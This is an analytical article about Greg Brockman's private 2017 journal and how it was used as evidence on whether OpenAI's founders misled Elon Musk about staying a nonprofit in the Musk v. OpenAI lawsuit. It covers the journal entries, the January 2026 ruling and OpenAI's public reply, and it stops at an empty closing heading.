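# Greg Brockman's private journal as evidence of whether OpenAI meant to stay a nonprofit

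## The 2017 dispute over OpenAI's structure and the lawsuit that followed

Greg Brockman is a co-founder and the president of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. In 2017, when OpenAI was still a small nonprofit laboratory, he kept a private typed journal, and some of the entries weigh turning the laboratory into a business. Elon Musk, another co-founder, later sued the company. His lawyers obtained the journal and offered it as proof that Brockman and his colleagues told Musk they supported the nonprofit while planning to abandon it. OpenAI says the same entries show that they had not yet made up their minds. Which reading is right depends on what the founders were arguing about that year and what exactly they told Musk.

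### The founding and the cost of computing

Four men founded OpenAI in December 2015. Musk ran Tesla and SpaceX, Sam Altman worked at the startup accelerator Y Combinator, Ilya Sutskever was a machine-learning researcher who had left Google, and Brockman handled much of the early hiring. They wanted someone other than Google to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers treats this history as undisputed in the January 2026 ruling that sent the case to trial (on FindLaw as *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*). The founders declared that their technology would benefit the public and that OpenAI was not organized "for the private gain of any person." Musk and Altman became co-chairs.

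Musk gave about $38 million. By the judge's account, this included $5 million a quarter in 2016 and 2017, and $12.7 million in office rent, which he kept paying until September 2020. OpenAI put Musk's total at under $45 million and said that others had given over $90 million, according to *OpenAI reveals emails showing Elon Musk backed its plans* (Metz and Ghaffary, 2024). Before the launch, Musk had urged the others to announce a $1 billion funding commitment and offered to cover whatever other donors did not.

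The cost of computing made these sums look small. In early 2017 OpenAI was training a program to play the video game Dota 2, and the program kept improving as the researchers gave it more processors. *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (OpenAI, 2024) reproduces the emails from that summer. On June 12 Sutskever told Musk that the smallest cluster of machines a competitive laboratory needed had grown ten- to a hundredfold. A month later he proposed going from 600 graphics processors, the chips that do most of the computation in training, to 5,000, which he estimated would cost up to $12 million for the equipment and $5–6 million to run over the next year. Musk's quarterly checks would just about have covered that. But Sutskever expected hardware costs to grow exponentially, and he guessed that reaching AGI would cost less than $10 billion in total.

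In March 2024, OpenAI said all the founders had understood that they would need billions of dollars a year, far more than they thought a nonprofit could raise. Opinion was more divided in September 2017. Brockman and Sutskever still believed that a determined effort could bring in hundreds of millions in donations, while Altman saw a definite path only to tens of millions. Even the higher figure was well short of billions a year.

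A nonprofit corporation can pay salaries and accept gifts, but it has no shareholders and nobody can collect its surplus, so it cannot offer investors a return. The founders' "b-corp" is legally a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with shareholders and a stated public mission. A nonprofit can also control a for-profit subsidiary, in which case investors put money into the subsidiary and the nonprofit's board keeps final authority.

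Because of that combination, "staying a nonprofit" can mean either having no for-profit arm or keeping a nonprofit in charge of one. Musk testified in 2026 that he had not opposed a for-profit arm so long as it served the nonprofit (Michigan Public, 2026). Much of the quarrel about who betrayed what depends on which meaning is used.

### Musk and the b-corp

Musk was open to changing OpenAI's structure before the dispute began. On July 13, 2017, Brockman wrote about a meeting with Musk to Shivon Zilis, an OpenAI adviser who acted as a go-between for Musk and the other founders. He reported that Musk had said the nonprofit structure was "def the right one early on, may not be the right one now," and added that he and Sutskever agreed. A week later Brockman wrote to Musk that OpenAI should remain a nonprofit through the end of the year and do its research and hardware work in a for-profit from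 2018. On August 11, OpenAI's Dota program beat a top professional player one-on-one, which Musk called "the triggering event" for the next step.

According to notes of a September call printed in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), Musk wanted to work out how to "transition from non-profit to something which is essentially philanthropic endeavor," and suggested a b-corp or an ordinary corporation. Sutskever preferred a new company with a duty to the mission. Musk agreed that this sounded better, and said of the existing organization: "would not shut down the non-profit, should still exist in some form."

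The judge wrote that Musk insisted throughout these talks that OpenAI remain a "philanthropic endeavor." In the call notes, however, Musk uses those words for the new company, which might be a b-corp. The notes therefore weaken any claim that he wanted a pure nonprofit all along. They are less clear about control, since "in some form" leaves open whether the nonprofit would govern the new company or only exist alongside it.

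The talks failed over control. Musk wanted a majority of the equity and to be chief executive. In an email of September 13, he proposed to appoint four directors to the others' three, so that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company," though he added that this would change quickly. On September 15, his wealth manager registered a public benefit corporation, Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc., to serve as the new entity. Musk said at trial that growth would have diluted both his stake and his board majority, according to PBS's *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings in trial*. OpenAI concedes that the others came close to accepting his terms.

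Brockman and Sutskever drew back on September 20. In an email to Musk and Altman that Brockman also signed, Sutskever wrote that the proposed structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI," and that OpenAI existed to avoid an "AGI dictatorship." He also asked Altman several awkward questions, including why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him. He and Brockman admitted that they had let the prospect of a financial return two or three years off drive their decisions, and that "We did not speak our full truth during the negotiation." Musk therefore had both admissions in writing almost seven weeks before the journal entry that his lawyers later relied on most.

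### The September assurances

Musk replied nine minutes later, "Guys, I've had enough." He told them to either "go do something on your own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit." He said he would "no longer fund OpenAI until you have made a firm commitment to stay," because otherwise he was a fool providing free funding for their startup. Within the hour he added that he was not giving them an ultimatum to accept his earlier terms, which were no longer on offer.

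*OpenAI Email Archives*, a compilation of messages released in the lawsuit and on OpenAI's blog, contains the answers from the next two days. Altman wrote to Musk on the morning of September 21: "i remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" On September 22 Zilis told Musk that Brockman and Sutskever "said they would like to continue with the non-profit structure." That evening she sent him Altman's position as she had heard it: "Great with keeping non-profit and continuing to support it."

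Brockman wrote none of these lines, and only the first was written by the man whose view it gives. According to the ruling, Brockman assured Musk "via email to" Zilis, but in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* the email is from Zilis to Musk. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* also attributes the line to her. Brockman may well have said just what she reported, but the line is her paraphrase, so it isn't reliable evidence of his exact words.

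In its October 2025 request for a ruling without trial, OpenAI (2025) argued that the lines were "at best, expressions of present feeling," and partly second-hand. The wording supports reading them as feelings rather than promises, because "enthusiastic," "would like to" and "great with" all describe attitudes and don't commit anyone to future action. Zilis's next sentence also suggests that the founders had not yet made a commitment. She wrote that Brockman and Sutskever knew that, for this to work, they would have to guarantee not to leave and "go off doing something else." Musk replied, "Ok."

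The context supports Musk's case. He had just said he would stop paying unless he got a firm commitment, and anyone who responded with enthusiasm for the nonprofit could expect to reassure him. Zilis also relayed that almost everyone at OpenAI had heard the for-profit was not happening, which made the matter sound settled. Early in the case, before the evidence was in, the judge called it a "toss-up" whether Musk had identified legally binding promises, and let the claim go forward.

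Zilis's testimony supported OpenAI's side. Under cross-examination in May 2026, she conceded that she knew of no promise to keep OpenAI a nonprofit or to refrain from creating a for-profit subsidiary (Local News Matters, 2026). She had worked for Musk at three of his companies and is the mother of four of his children, so she had little reason to favor OpenAI. But the founders also talked to Musk without her, so they could have made a promise she did not know about.

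Brockman's private journal matters to the case because even a statement of preference can be a lie, if the speaker does not have the preference. If Brockman did not want to continue with the nonprofit on September 22, the report of his wishes was false when Musk received it, whether or not it was a promise. If he did want to continue but changed his mind by November, the report was true when he gave it, and the complaint against him becomes that he failed to tell Musk of the change.

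### The commitment terms

Most of what is known about what happened next comes from OpenAI. By its account, Zilis told Brockman and Sutskever in early October that Musk wanted them to "commit" to the nonprofit by giving him two more board seats, agreeing not to quit for a period of time, and signing a non-solicitation agreement (a promise not to recruit an organization's staff after leaving it). OpenAI says the two men considered these terms but never accepted them. They doubted the nonprofit could raise enough capital, and they worried that Musk would remain free to start a competitor. They also asked Zilis whether a b-corp with Musk was still possible. According to OpenAI, she answered that Musk had told her it could be, but not for another six to nine months.

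OpenAI published this account in January 2026, during the lawsuit, and it is clearly useful to the defense. Brockman wrote about being "committed" in his journal a month after the October exchange, and the word looks more innocent if it refers to a set of terms on offer than if it means loyalty to the nonprofit in general. The account has some support from outside the company. At trial, OpenAI's lawyer questioned Zilis about evidence that Brockman and Sutskever never agreed to Musk's proposal that they stay for two years and not recruit employees after leaving. That proposal matches two of the three terms. The account also fits Musk's September 20 email, in which he asked for a commitment "to stay," and Zilis's remark two days later about a guarantee. The only source for the third term, the extra board seats, is OpenAI itself.

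### Musk's departure and the lawsuit

Musk next proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla, whose revenue would pay for the research, but the others declined. He resigned from the board on February 20, 2018. His quarterly gifts had already stopped, in August 2017 according to OpenAI, a month before the September assurances. He kept paying the office rent, which came to just under $10 million over the following three years. The rent makes up most of the money he could have given in reliance on what Altman and Brockman told him that September.

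On March 11, 2019, OpenAI announced a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP. According to OpenAI's counterclaims against Musk (OpenAI, 2025), the nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary, investors and employees could earn returns up to a cap, and anything beyond the cap went to the nonprofit. The nonprofit moved its employees and substantially all of its intellectual property into the subsidiary. Altman had sent Musk a draft of the terms in August 2018 and got no response. When the news came out, Musk asked Altman to make clear that Musk had no financial interest in the for-profit arm.

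OpenAI changed its structure again in October 2025. The for-profit is now a public benefit corporation, a b-corp in the language of 2017. The nonprofit controls it and owns a stake that OpenAI valued at about $130 billion in January 2026. Formally, this resembles what Musk discussed on the September call, but the journal cannot show whether the nonprofit's control is real.

Musk first sued in state court in February 2024, dropped that case in June, and filed a federal suit in August. One of the federal suit's main claims was breach of a charitable trust, which is property given for a stated charitable purpose that the recipient must by law serve. Musk said he had donated on the condition that OpenAI stay a nonprofit and keep its technology open source. He also claimed fraud, based on the September assurances. In January 2026 the judge let both claims go to trial. In May she adopted an advisory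 jury's verdict for OpenAI and dismissed them, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*. Brockman's journal came into the case through discovery, the pretrial stage when each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath.

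## What Brockman wrote in 2017 and what he told Musk

### The journal as a document

Brockman kept the journal on a laptop, starting in 2010, five years before OpenAI existed. Musk's lawyers received hundreds of pages, only some of which are public. Lopatto and Lawler (2026) report in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* that Brockman described the contents at trial as jotted, disorganized thoughts that sometimes contradicted each other.

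In the 2017 pages of Brockman's journal, sentences break off halfway, and Musk is sometimes just "E." When Brockman wrote down a conversation, he put each speaker's name before their words and used his initials, "gdb," for himself. A line in the journal may therefore be his own opinion or his record of someone else's.

OpenAI accepts that the journal is real, as Tom's Hardware noted in *OpenAI cofounder's notes seemingly point to plan with Altman to oust Musk*. The January 2026 ruling, available on FindLaw, quotes short passages from September 2017, from the November 6 entry, and from an entry some days later. OpenAI then published much longer extracts from the November 6 entry, with one marked cut, but nothing from the other two. Readers can therefore check the context of most of the November 6 lines, but they have little beyond the judge's excerpts for the September ones.

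### The "$1B" passage and its date

The founders had been discussing how to divide a for-profit company since August 2017. The first proposal was an equal split among the four. Brockman testified that Musk rejected it and said he could start another AI company with one tweet (Lopatto and Lawler). By September, Brockman and Sutskever were proposing 51.20 percent for Musk and 11.01 percent for each of the other three, in a document listed in The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026).

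Brockman wrote in the journal, "This is the only chance we have to get out from Elon." He asked himself whether Musk was the "glorious leader" he would pick, and then, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" After a passage omitted from the judge's quotation, Brockman wrote that accepting Musk's terms "nukes two things": the founders' "ability to choose (though maybe we could overrule him)" and "the economics."

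Brockman clearly wanted to be free of Musk, and he cared about getting rich. In asking about a billion dollars, he assumed a for-profit company of some kind, either OpenAI's or a new one. With an 11.01 percent stake, he would have needed the company to be worth about $9 billion to reach that amount. The excerpts don't include an answer to his question. They also don't make clear whether getting "out from Elon" meant leaving OpenAI or keeping it without Musk.

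Accounts disagree on when he wrote this. The judge dates the lines to September, while Local News Matters places the billion-dollar question in August. Atkins (2026), in *'What Will Take Me To $1B?'*, puts it just days after Brockman told Musk that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit. If that refers to the September assurances, he wrote it in the last days of September. Daily Journal's *Musk lawyer presses co-founder on billions in OpenAI trial* dates it only to discussions about a possible for-profit subsidiary.

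It matters when Brockman wrote the lines. Until September 20, he was negotiating with Musk over shares in a for-profit, so it was no secret that the founders were thinking about money. But if he wrote them after September 22, he was asking how to make a billion dollars within days of Zilis telling Musk that Brockman would like to continue with the nonprofit. That would make her report of his wishes look false.

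The wording suggests the earlier date. Musk withdrew his terms for the for-profit on September 20, and OpenAI says the commitment terms came only in early October. The remark about overruling Musk also resembles a message Zilis sent him in August. According to The Verge, she wrote that Brockman and Sutskever wondered about a "creative overrule position" for cases in which everyone else disagreed with him. But Musk's demand on September 20 for a firm commitment to stay might also count as "terms," and a commitment to a nonprofit would certainly have ruined the economics. September is the safest month to assign the passage to, because the judge was citing the exhibit itself and Brockman's deposition. The first three weeks seem likelier than the last, but the public record doesn't establish the date. Without a firmer date, the passage is good evidence of a motive but weak evidence that the September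 assurances were insincere.

### Altman, Sutskever and the b-corp

According to OpenAI, by early November the founders were looking for a way to avoid ending up inside Tesla. The first extract it gives from the November 6 entry records Brockman, Altman and Sutskever discussing what to tell Musk. Altman suggested saying that they wanted to do OpenAI and that it was fine if Musk wanted to do AI inside Tesla. Sutskever didn't want Tesla to be the only strategy. Brockman asked why they should accept a similar effort there, and Altman replied that it wouldn't work. Altman also wanted Musk to "stay on board, not go to war."

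Nobody in this conversation insisted on a for-profit. Brockman recorded Sutskever as saying his preferences were "not set in stone," that he had "some pref for b-corp," and that he "can be made happy in the non-profit world." Altman said he cared most about keeping Brockman and Sutskever motivated. If they weren't happy with the nonprofit, he said, "let's figure out the b-corp." His next sentence begins "If you don't want e involved" and breaks off. So about six weeks after telling Musk he was enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure, Altman was willing to give it up if his colleagues wanted something else.

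Under his next heading, "ilya and me breakfast," Brockman wrote, "conclusion is we truly want the b-corp." He added that they also wanted to get back to work and that it wasn't very clear how to get there. "Truly want" is much stronger than "some pref," and "we" refers to two people, since the heading doesn't include Altman. The line is solid evidence of what Brockman preferred that day, but it doesn't show how long he had preferred it.

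Other lines in the same entry are less definite. Brockman wrote that they "would have preferred the b-corp," as if it were no longer available, but that "we prefer the non-profit to tesla." He also ranked the ways forward: first a b-corp with an appropriate control structure, then a nonprofit with lots of funding, then quitting to do their own thing. The nonprofit was thus an acceptable second choice if it had money. OpenAI quotes these lines in its commentary without showing where in the entry they come, so readers cannot tell whether Brockman came to favor the nonprofit more or less as he wrote.

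### What to say to Musk

The second extract starts with a broken-off remark about Musk starting a competitor. Brockman then wrote that they "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit," and that he didn't want to say it, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie."

Brockman was deciding what to tell Musk, and he ruled out saying they were committed to the nonprofit because that might prove false. The passage shows that he thought a b-corp within three months was a real possibility, and that he knew a declaration of commitment would amount to a lie if that happened. It is not a confession that he had already lied. The public text of the passage doesn't mention the September assurances, so it doesn't show whether he thought Musk already believed they were committed.

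He then drafted an alternative: "right now we have these concerns, we want to see the fundraising landscape." He guessed that the world would look totally different after two projects, a robot hand and "5v5," presumably the five-a-side version of Dota. He estimated that OpenAI would need no more than $150 million for 2018 and thought more money wouldn't make it go faster at that point.

This draft does not make the false promise, but it leaves out what Brockman and Sutskever had concluded at breakfast. Musk would learn that they had concerns about the nonprofit, but not that they wanted something else.

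Brockman then worried about whether things would end well if Musk started a competitor, and noted that they had a "great position of power" which could disappear quickly. A stray bullet point follows, "policy gradients," a family of methods for training AI by trial and error, so he may have stopped there and come back later. When he returned to the subject, he wrote that he was "not feeling so great about all of this" and that "the true answer is that we want him out."

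It's unclear whom Brockman meant by "we." Altman had just said he would prefer to have Musk involved. Elsewhere in the entry, Brockman wrote that Sutskever felt "we morally should not be kicking elon out" and that they should try to make the nonprofit work and persuade Musk to stay. Brockman faced questions about this at his deposition, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Juicy details from Greg Brockman's deposition*. The "we" sentence is good evidence that Brockman wanted Musk gone, but not that he, Altman and Sutskever had agreed on it.

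Brockman next wrote down a talk with Zilis, who had asked how they were going to raise "the billions in the non-profit." So Musk's go-between also doubted that donations could provide the money. The entry doesn't make clear whether she told Musk any of this.

Straight after this, Brockman wrote that he "can't see us turning this into a for-profit without a very nasty fight." He added that he was thinking about the office, and that they were in the office. He may have been thinking of the rent. In 2016 Musk had written to his wealth manager that he was "personally on the hook" for the building and didn't want Altman on the lease, according to an email described by The Verge. Brockman then predicted that Musk's story "will correctly be that we weren't honest with him" about "still wanting to do the for profit just without him."

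This is the hardest passage in the journal to read innocently, mostly because the word "correctly" means that Brockman expected Musk's accusation to be true. The word "still" also counts against him, because it suggests that he had wanted a for-profit continuously since the summer. If so, what Zilis told Musk on September 22 misled Musk about what Brockman wanted.

But Brockman was describing what Musk could say if they turned OpenAI into a for-profit, and he had just written that he couldn't see that happening without a fight. He also wrote that they weren't honest "in the end" without specifying when that was. He could have meant September or the conversation he was about to have, in which he planned to talk about concerns and fundraising. If he meant the conversation, he knew that his careful draft would still leave Musk with the wrong idea.

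### The meeting with Musk

OpenAI's extract omits text at this point and resumes with Musk already talking. The best source for what Brockman and Sutskever said to him is a sentence from the same exhibit that the judge quotes in the ruling. Brockman noted that they told Musk they wanted to "get more results in the non-profit and to fundraise there." The sentence isn't in OpenAI's extract, so it probably comes from the omitted part.

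That is close to the draft. It describes something they meant to try and makes no promise about what they would do if it failed. The judge puts it more strongly, writing that Brockman and Altman told Musk they "remained committed" to the nonprofit structure. In the public lines of his notes, Brockman never records using the word "committed" with Musk, and earlier in the entry he had decided not to.

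Musk was discouraging about the money. By Brockman's account, he said that fundraising was "super hard" and that he had worked on Bill Gates, who didn't even stop by the office. He hadn't expected to provide 70 percent of the cash. He said donors would "run to the hills" when they saw the $10 billion. Still, he said to go ahead, and he was happy to give new backers any fancy title they wanted and to diminish his own.

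Musk knew how much money the founders thought they would need, and he didn't believe a nonprofit could raise it. The public text doesn't show anyone telling him that Brockman and Sutskever preferred a b-corp, or that Brockman wanted him out.

Brockman was pleased, writing that this was "definitely the best this meeting could have gone." They now had a goal, and if they failed they would "deal with it then." He then recorded another realization from the meeting, that "it'd be wrong to steal the non-profit from" Musk. Converting to a b-corp without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt," he wrote, "and he's really not an idiot."

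Brockman condemns the idea in this passage, so it isn't a record of a plan to carry it out. But he had evidently considered it. Earlier in the same entry he wrote that they wanted the b-corp and that they wanted Musk out, which together mean a b-corp without Musk. His remark about Musk not being an idiot could express respect or a practical worry that Musk would notice. It's also unclear how much Brockman meant by "convert." He might have meant only turning the nonprofit itself into a company, or also creating a for-profit subsidiary like the one OpenAI created in 2019.

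### "Our plan" and the January email

Despite this scruple, Brockman was still interested in a for-profit. Some days later, under the heading "our plan," he wrote that "it would be nice to be making the billions" and that "we've been thinking that maybe we should flip to a for profit." TokenFeed's *Greg Brockman's journal attends the OpenAI trial*, a second-hand summary of the trial coverage, quotes another line from the journal, "making money for us sounds great and all." People usually follow "and all" with a "but," and the quotation ends too soon to show whether Brockman did.

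Brockman described "our plan" tentatively, using "maybe" and "thinking," but he was considering a conversion again within days of telling Musk that they would raise money in the nonprofit. The published fragments don't indicate whether Musk was to be part of it. A conversion that included him would have been compatible with what Brockman wrote after the meeting, while one without him was what Brockman had just called morally bankrupt.

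On New Year's Day 2018, less than two months after writing that they wanted Musk out, Brockman sent Musk a thank-you note that said "it's an honor to work alongside you." An email later that month is more important because it addressed OpenAI's structure, which the note did not. Brockman told Musk that OpenAI's "biggest tool is the moral high ground" and that it should try its best to remain a nonprofit. He added that "our fiduciary duty should be to humanity," according to *OpenAI Co-Founder Greg Brockman Defends Company's For-Profit Pivot*.

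"Try our best" is only a promise of effort. But this time the words were Brockman's own, and he gave a moral reason for staying a nonprofit. Of everything Musk is known to have heard from him, this email is the hardest to reconcile with the "our plan" entry. Brockman may have changed his mind in the two months between them, but if he hadn't, he was recommending to Musk a structure he privately hoped to leave.

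It is unclear what Musk understood by "non-profit" that January, because the founders were also discussing an initial coin offering (ICO) with him, a public sale of digital tokens that they hoped would raise $10 billion. OpenAI says that the plan would have involved a for-profit subsidiary and that Musk agreed to it in mid-January. By the end of the month he had turned against it. "I have considered the ICO approach and will not support it," he wrote, in an email quoted by The Verge. Only OpenAI says that he had agreed to the plan, but if its account is right, Musk knew that "remaining a nonprofit" might include a for-profit arm.

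The three months mentioned in the "lie" passage ended in early February 2018, two weeks before Musk left the board. OpenAI had not become a b-corp by then, and it did not create its for-profit subsidiary until more than a year later.

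## The January 2026 ruling and OpenAI's reply

### How the entries became public

Cohen's *The Secret Diary That Has Spilled Into the Musk vs. OpenAI Feud* reports that nobody outside the case knew about the journal until January 2026. That month, Musk's lawyers revealed that they had it and had questioned Brockman about specific passages.

On October 17, 2025, OpenAI asked for summary judgment, a ruling that ends a claim before trial because no material fact is in dispute, on the four claims against it that were then heading for trial. On the fraud claim, its lawyers argued that the record was "devoid of any actionable misrepresentation," that Musk had not justifiably relied on what the founders told him, and that he had sued too late. To get that claim to trial, Musk's lawyers had to point to evidence a jury could use, so they attached entries from Brockman's journal to their opposing brief,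 which they filed sometime before the hearing on January 7, 2026. The exhibits were under seal at first, so the public could not read them.

Entries from Brockman's journal were unsealed in early January, though reports differ on the details. Business Insider's *Diary entries, text messages, and late-night emails* reported that more than 100 documents, including journal entries, became public "on Tuesday." *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (Heath, 2026), published on Friday, January 16, put the release in the previous week. Together, these reports suggest January 6, the day before the hearing. Yet on January 18 the legal blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World said the journal was still under seal, while another of its posts that day quoted from the unsealed exhibits.

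Both posts may be partly right. In her January 15 ruling, the judge granted the parties' joint request to keep some material sealed, saying that much of it was irrelevant to the motions. She said she would look again at any document the parties used at trial. The public could therefore read only a selection that month, most of it included because one side's lawyers thought it useful.

### Musk's brief

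In the passages of the brief that OpenAI later reprinted, Musk's lawyers wrote that his co-founders "secretly had other plans." They first cited the conclusion from Brockman's breakfast with Sutskever, that "we truly want the b-corp." They then wrote that Brockman "privately fretted about concealing their plans from Musk," and quoted the "lie," "not honest" and "morally bankrupt" passages one after another.

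These quotations are better evidence of a secret preference than of a secret plan. Just after the breakfast line, Brockman wrote that it wasn't very clear how to get to a b-corp, but the brief's quotation ends before that remark. "Fretted about concealing" is also a loose description of the "lie" passage, in which Brockman was trying to avoid a false statement, though it fits the "not honest" passage much better.

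The brief also cuts that passage short. Brockman predicted that Musk would correctly accuse them of dishonesty about "still wanting to do the for profit just without him," but Musk's lawyers ended the quotation at "for profit." The shortened version makes the founders seem to have hidden that they wanted a for-profit at all, though Musk had spent that summer negotiating for one. The full sentence describes them hiding only that they still wanted one without him. The cut didn't entirely favor Musk, since the missing words also make Brockman look colder.

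The judge's line in the ruling about Musk insisting on a "philanthropic endeavor" closely follows a sentence in the brief. Both sentences leave out that he was describing a possible b-corp.

### What the judge decided

At the hearing, Judge Gonzalez Rogers said a jury must decide whether Altman had promised Musk, when they founded OpenAI, that it would not convert to a for-profit, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Won't Shake Musk's Fraud Suit Ahead of Trial, Judge Says* (2026). Heath quotes her saying the case was partly about "whether a jury believes the people who will testify." She issued her written ruling eight days later.

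A judge deciding a summary judgment motion must view the evidence in the light most favorable to the side resisting the motion, here Musk, and draw every justified inference in his favor. If a line in the journal can reasonably be read as either evidence of wrongdoing or innocent, she must assume the first reading when ruling on the motion and leave the choice between them to the jury.

Fraud in California requires a misrepresentation, knowledge that it is false, intent to make someone rely on it, justifiable reliance, and resulting damage. A broken promise doesn't normally qualify, because a promise concerns the future and plans change. Promissory fraud covers promises the speaker never meant to keep. Making a promise implies an intention to keep it, so a person without that intention misstates a present fact about what they intend. Notes that people write only for themselves are unusually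 good evidence of their intentions.

In the copy of the ruling on FindLaw, the legal analysis uses the journal in one place, where it discusses whether Musk had identified a misrepresentation. The judge wrote that Brockman's notes "could be read to suggest that Brockman intended to deceive" about the nonprofit, citing the "lie" and "not honest" passages. The "$1B" and "morally bankrupt" passages and the lines about "our plan" appear only in her account of the background.

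The judge had to conclude only that the evidence "could be read" as showing that Brockman had deceived Musk. She did not find that he had, or that this was the more likely reading. In a footnote to the background section, she noted that the parties may disagree about the "import or framing" of the facts, though not about the existence of the exhibits. Her "could be read" sentence concerns only Brockman. She cited what Altman had told Musk and Zilis as evidence of his state of mind, but no private notes.

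OpenAI had objected that the assurances came after Musk had given most of his money. The judge answered that their timing affected damages and the deadline for suing but did not stop the statements from counting as fraud. A commentator on the case told Fortune (2026) that a donor in Musk's position has to show that someone lied to him when he gave. By that test, only the office rent he paid after September 2017 would count.

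The rest of the fraud claim depended on other kinds of evidence. Musk had testified that he "started to suspect that he was being swindled" in 2017, and OpenAI argued that he therefore could not have relied on the founders' word. The judge weighed this against the founders' efforts to reassure him and his payments up to September 2020. Musk had three years to sue from when he discovered the fraud, or should have discovered it. He filed in August 2024, so the claim would fail if that date fell before August 2021. OpenAI pointed to the 2018 term sheet and the 2019 announcement of its for-profit subsidiary. Musk replied that these disclosures were "bare bones" and that he learned the full extent only in 2023. The judge left the disputes over reliance and timing to the jury.

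The judge allowed the charitable trust claim to go forward without relying on the journal. OpenAI argued that Musk had no right to sue, partly because his money had passed through intermediaries, and that he had made a general gift with no specific purpose. The judge rejected the first argument as a matter of law. On the second, she found a real dispute, based on Musk's own testimony, over whether he had attached the open-source and nonprofit conditions he claimed. A related constructive fraud claim survived because the trust claim did, and an unjust enrichment claim survived on separate grounds.

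On Musk's claim that Microsoft helped the founders breach their duties to donors, the judge relied on Microsoft's own documents, not the journal. They included a 2018 email in which Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew about its commercial plans.

So Musk would have had a trial even without Brockman's journal. But the fraud claim might have failed, because the journal is the only evidence the judge cited that either founder knew his assurances were false.

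### The missing condition

In her legal analysis, the judge wrote that Brockman could not say he was committed to the nonprofit "because that representation would be 'a lie.'" Brockman had written, "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie." Her version omits the condition and changes his "we" to "[he]."

In the shortened version, Brockman knew he was not committed, so any statement that he was would have been false when he made it. That is close to the definition of promissory fraud. In the original, whether the statement was false depended on what the founders did next, and the entry could have been written by someone who hadn't decided and didn't want to make a promise he might break.

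Dropping the condition probably did not affect the result. The judge had quoted the passage in full a few pages earlier, and the "not honest" passage was enough on its own to create a dispute for the jury. The full passage also shows Brockman's doubts. A person who thinks he may well do the opposite within three months isn't committed in any ordinary sense, and Brockman knew it. But both versions concern a statement that he was deciding not to make. To use the passage against the September assurances, a jury would have to infer that he already had the same doubts six weeks earlier.

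### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI replied on January 16, the day after the ruling, in a post that addressed Musk's brief and did not mention the judge. The company wrote that Musk had "cherry-picked" the journal entries. The post sets quotations from the brief beside longer extracts from the journal and from notes of the September call, with Musk's selections in blue and OpenAI's emphasis in red.

OpenAI's main argument is that, at the time of the "lie" passage, Brockman and Sutskever were still considering Musk's demand that they "commit" to the nonprofit. The company says they thought it would be deceptive to accept his terms and later create a for-profit without his approval, so they refused. "No one ever lied to Elon," it wrote, adding that no one told him they had accepted his terms when they hadn't.

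OpenAI's explanation of the "lie" passage is plausible. It accounts for the word "committed" and fits the next lines, in which Brockman drafts a noncommittal statement about fundraising. However, the published extracts contain no reference to board seats, a promise to stay or a non-solicitation agreement. The link between the passage and those terms comes from commentary OpenAI wrote eight years later as a defendant.

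The "not honest" passage is harder for OpenAI to explain. The company printed it in full but did not say why Brockman thought Musk's accusation would be correct. Brockman worried about hiding what they wanted, whereas one would expect him to worry about a broken agreement if the passage were only about accepting the terms and then breaking them.

OpenAI also wrote that the preference for a b-corp "was not a secret," because the founders had shared their thinking with Musk and his key staff. Taken literally, this conflicts with the journal, since Musk could not correctly accuse them of dishonesty about a preference he knew they had. The two accounts are consistent only if Musk's side knew just part of it. The only conversation from that autumn that OpenAI describes was with Zilis, about whether a b-corp with Musk was still possible, while Brockman was worried about one without him. OpenAI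 also says that a few weeks after the October exchange with Zilis, Musk called it a happy accident that the for-profit had not materialized. He seems to have thought the idea had been dropped, at least for the time being, and OpenAI doesn't report anyone telling him otherwise.

OpenAI's denial is also narrower than it first sounds. Musk needed to prove that the founders assured him of their support for the nonprofit when they didn't mean it, not that anyone falsely claimed to have accepted the commitment terms. The September assurances came before the terms, so the terms cannot explain them, and the post doesn't mention the assurances. OpenAI could have argued there that the assurances were honest in September and the founders' views changed afterward, which would have been a better defense.

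OpenAI also admitted something it didn't have to, writing, "In early November, we privately considered removing Elon from our board." That makes Brockman's wish to have Musk out look less like a passing mood. OpenAI gave reasons other than money, saying that Musk wanted to merge the laboratory into Tesla, seemed bent on starting a competitor anyway, and had blocked every structure that didn't give him control. It added that he had spoken of needing $80 billion for a city on Mars and, when the founders raised succession, of his children controlling AGI. It said the founders kept him on the board because they thought that was the moral thing to do, and it quoted a line from the journal in which Sutskever takes that view.

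OpenAI, too, chose which passages to quote. The marked cut in the November 6 entry comes right after the "not honest" passage, and the missing lines might have shown what Brockman meant. The post omits both the "$1B" passage and "our plan," though the judge had quoted them the day before. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI cofounder's journal seemingly outlines plot with Altman to oust Musk* pointed out that the company had not addressed the "$1B" passage.

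### Brockman's testimony on money

Brockman's 2025 deposition became public with the other exhibits. According to Chat GPT Is Eating the World, he testified that becoming a billionaire was a secondary motivation for his work at OpenAI, but that "it definitely mattered" to him. His wealth on paper eventually passed a billion dollars.

That answer fits the journal fairly well. It means the "$1B" passage had some bearing on what he did, without making money his main purpose. It is less useful for judging whether he deceived his co-founder, since he could have wanted a fortune and still told the truth about it.

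Musk's lawyers also asked Brockman about donations. In an email asking others to give, he had mentioned his own $100,000 gift, which he admitted he never made. The email also mentioned $10 million from Altman, and Brockman said he did not believe Altman had given that either. These answers are awkward for Brockman, even though they don't concern the b-corp, because his defense rests on his care not to say things that might turn out false.

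### How lawyers and reporters read the entries

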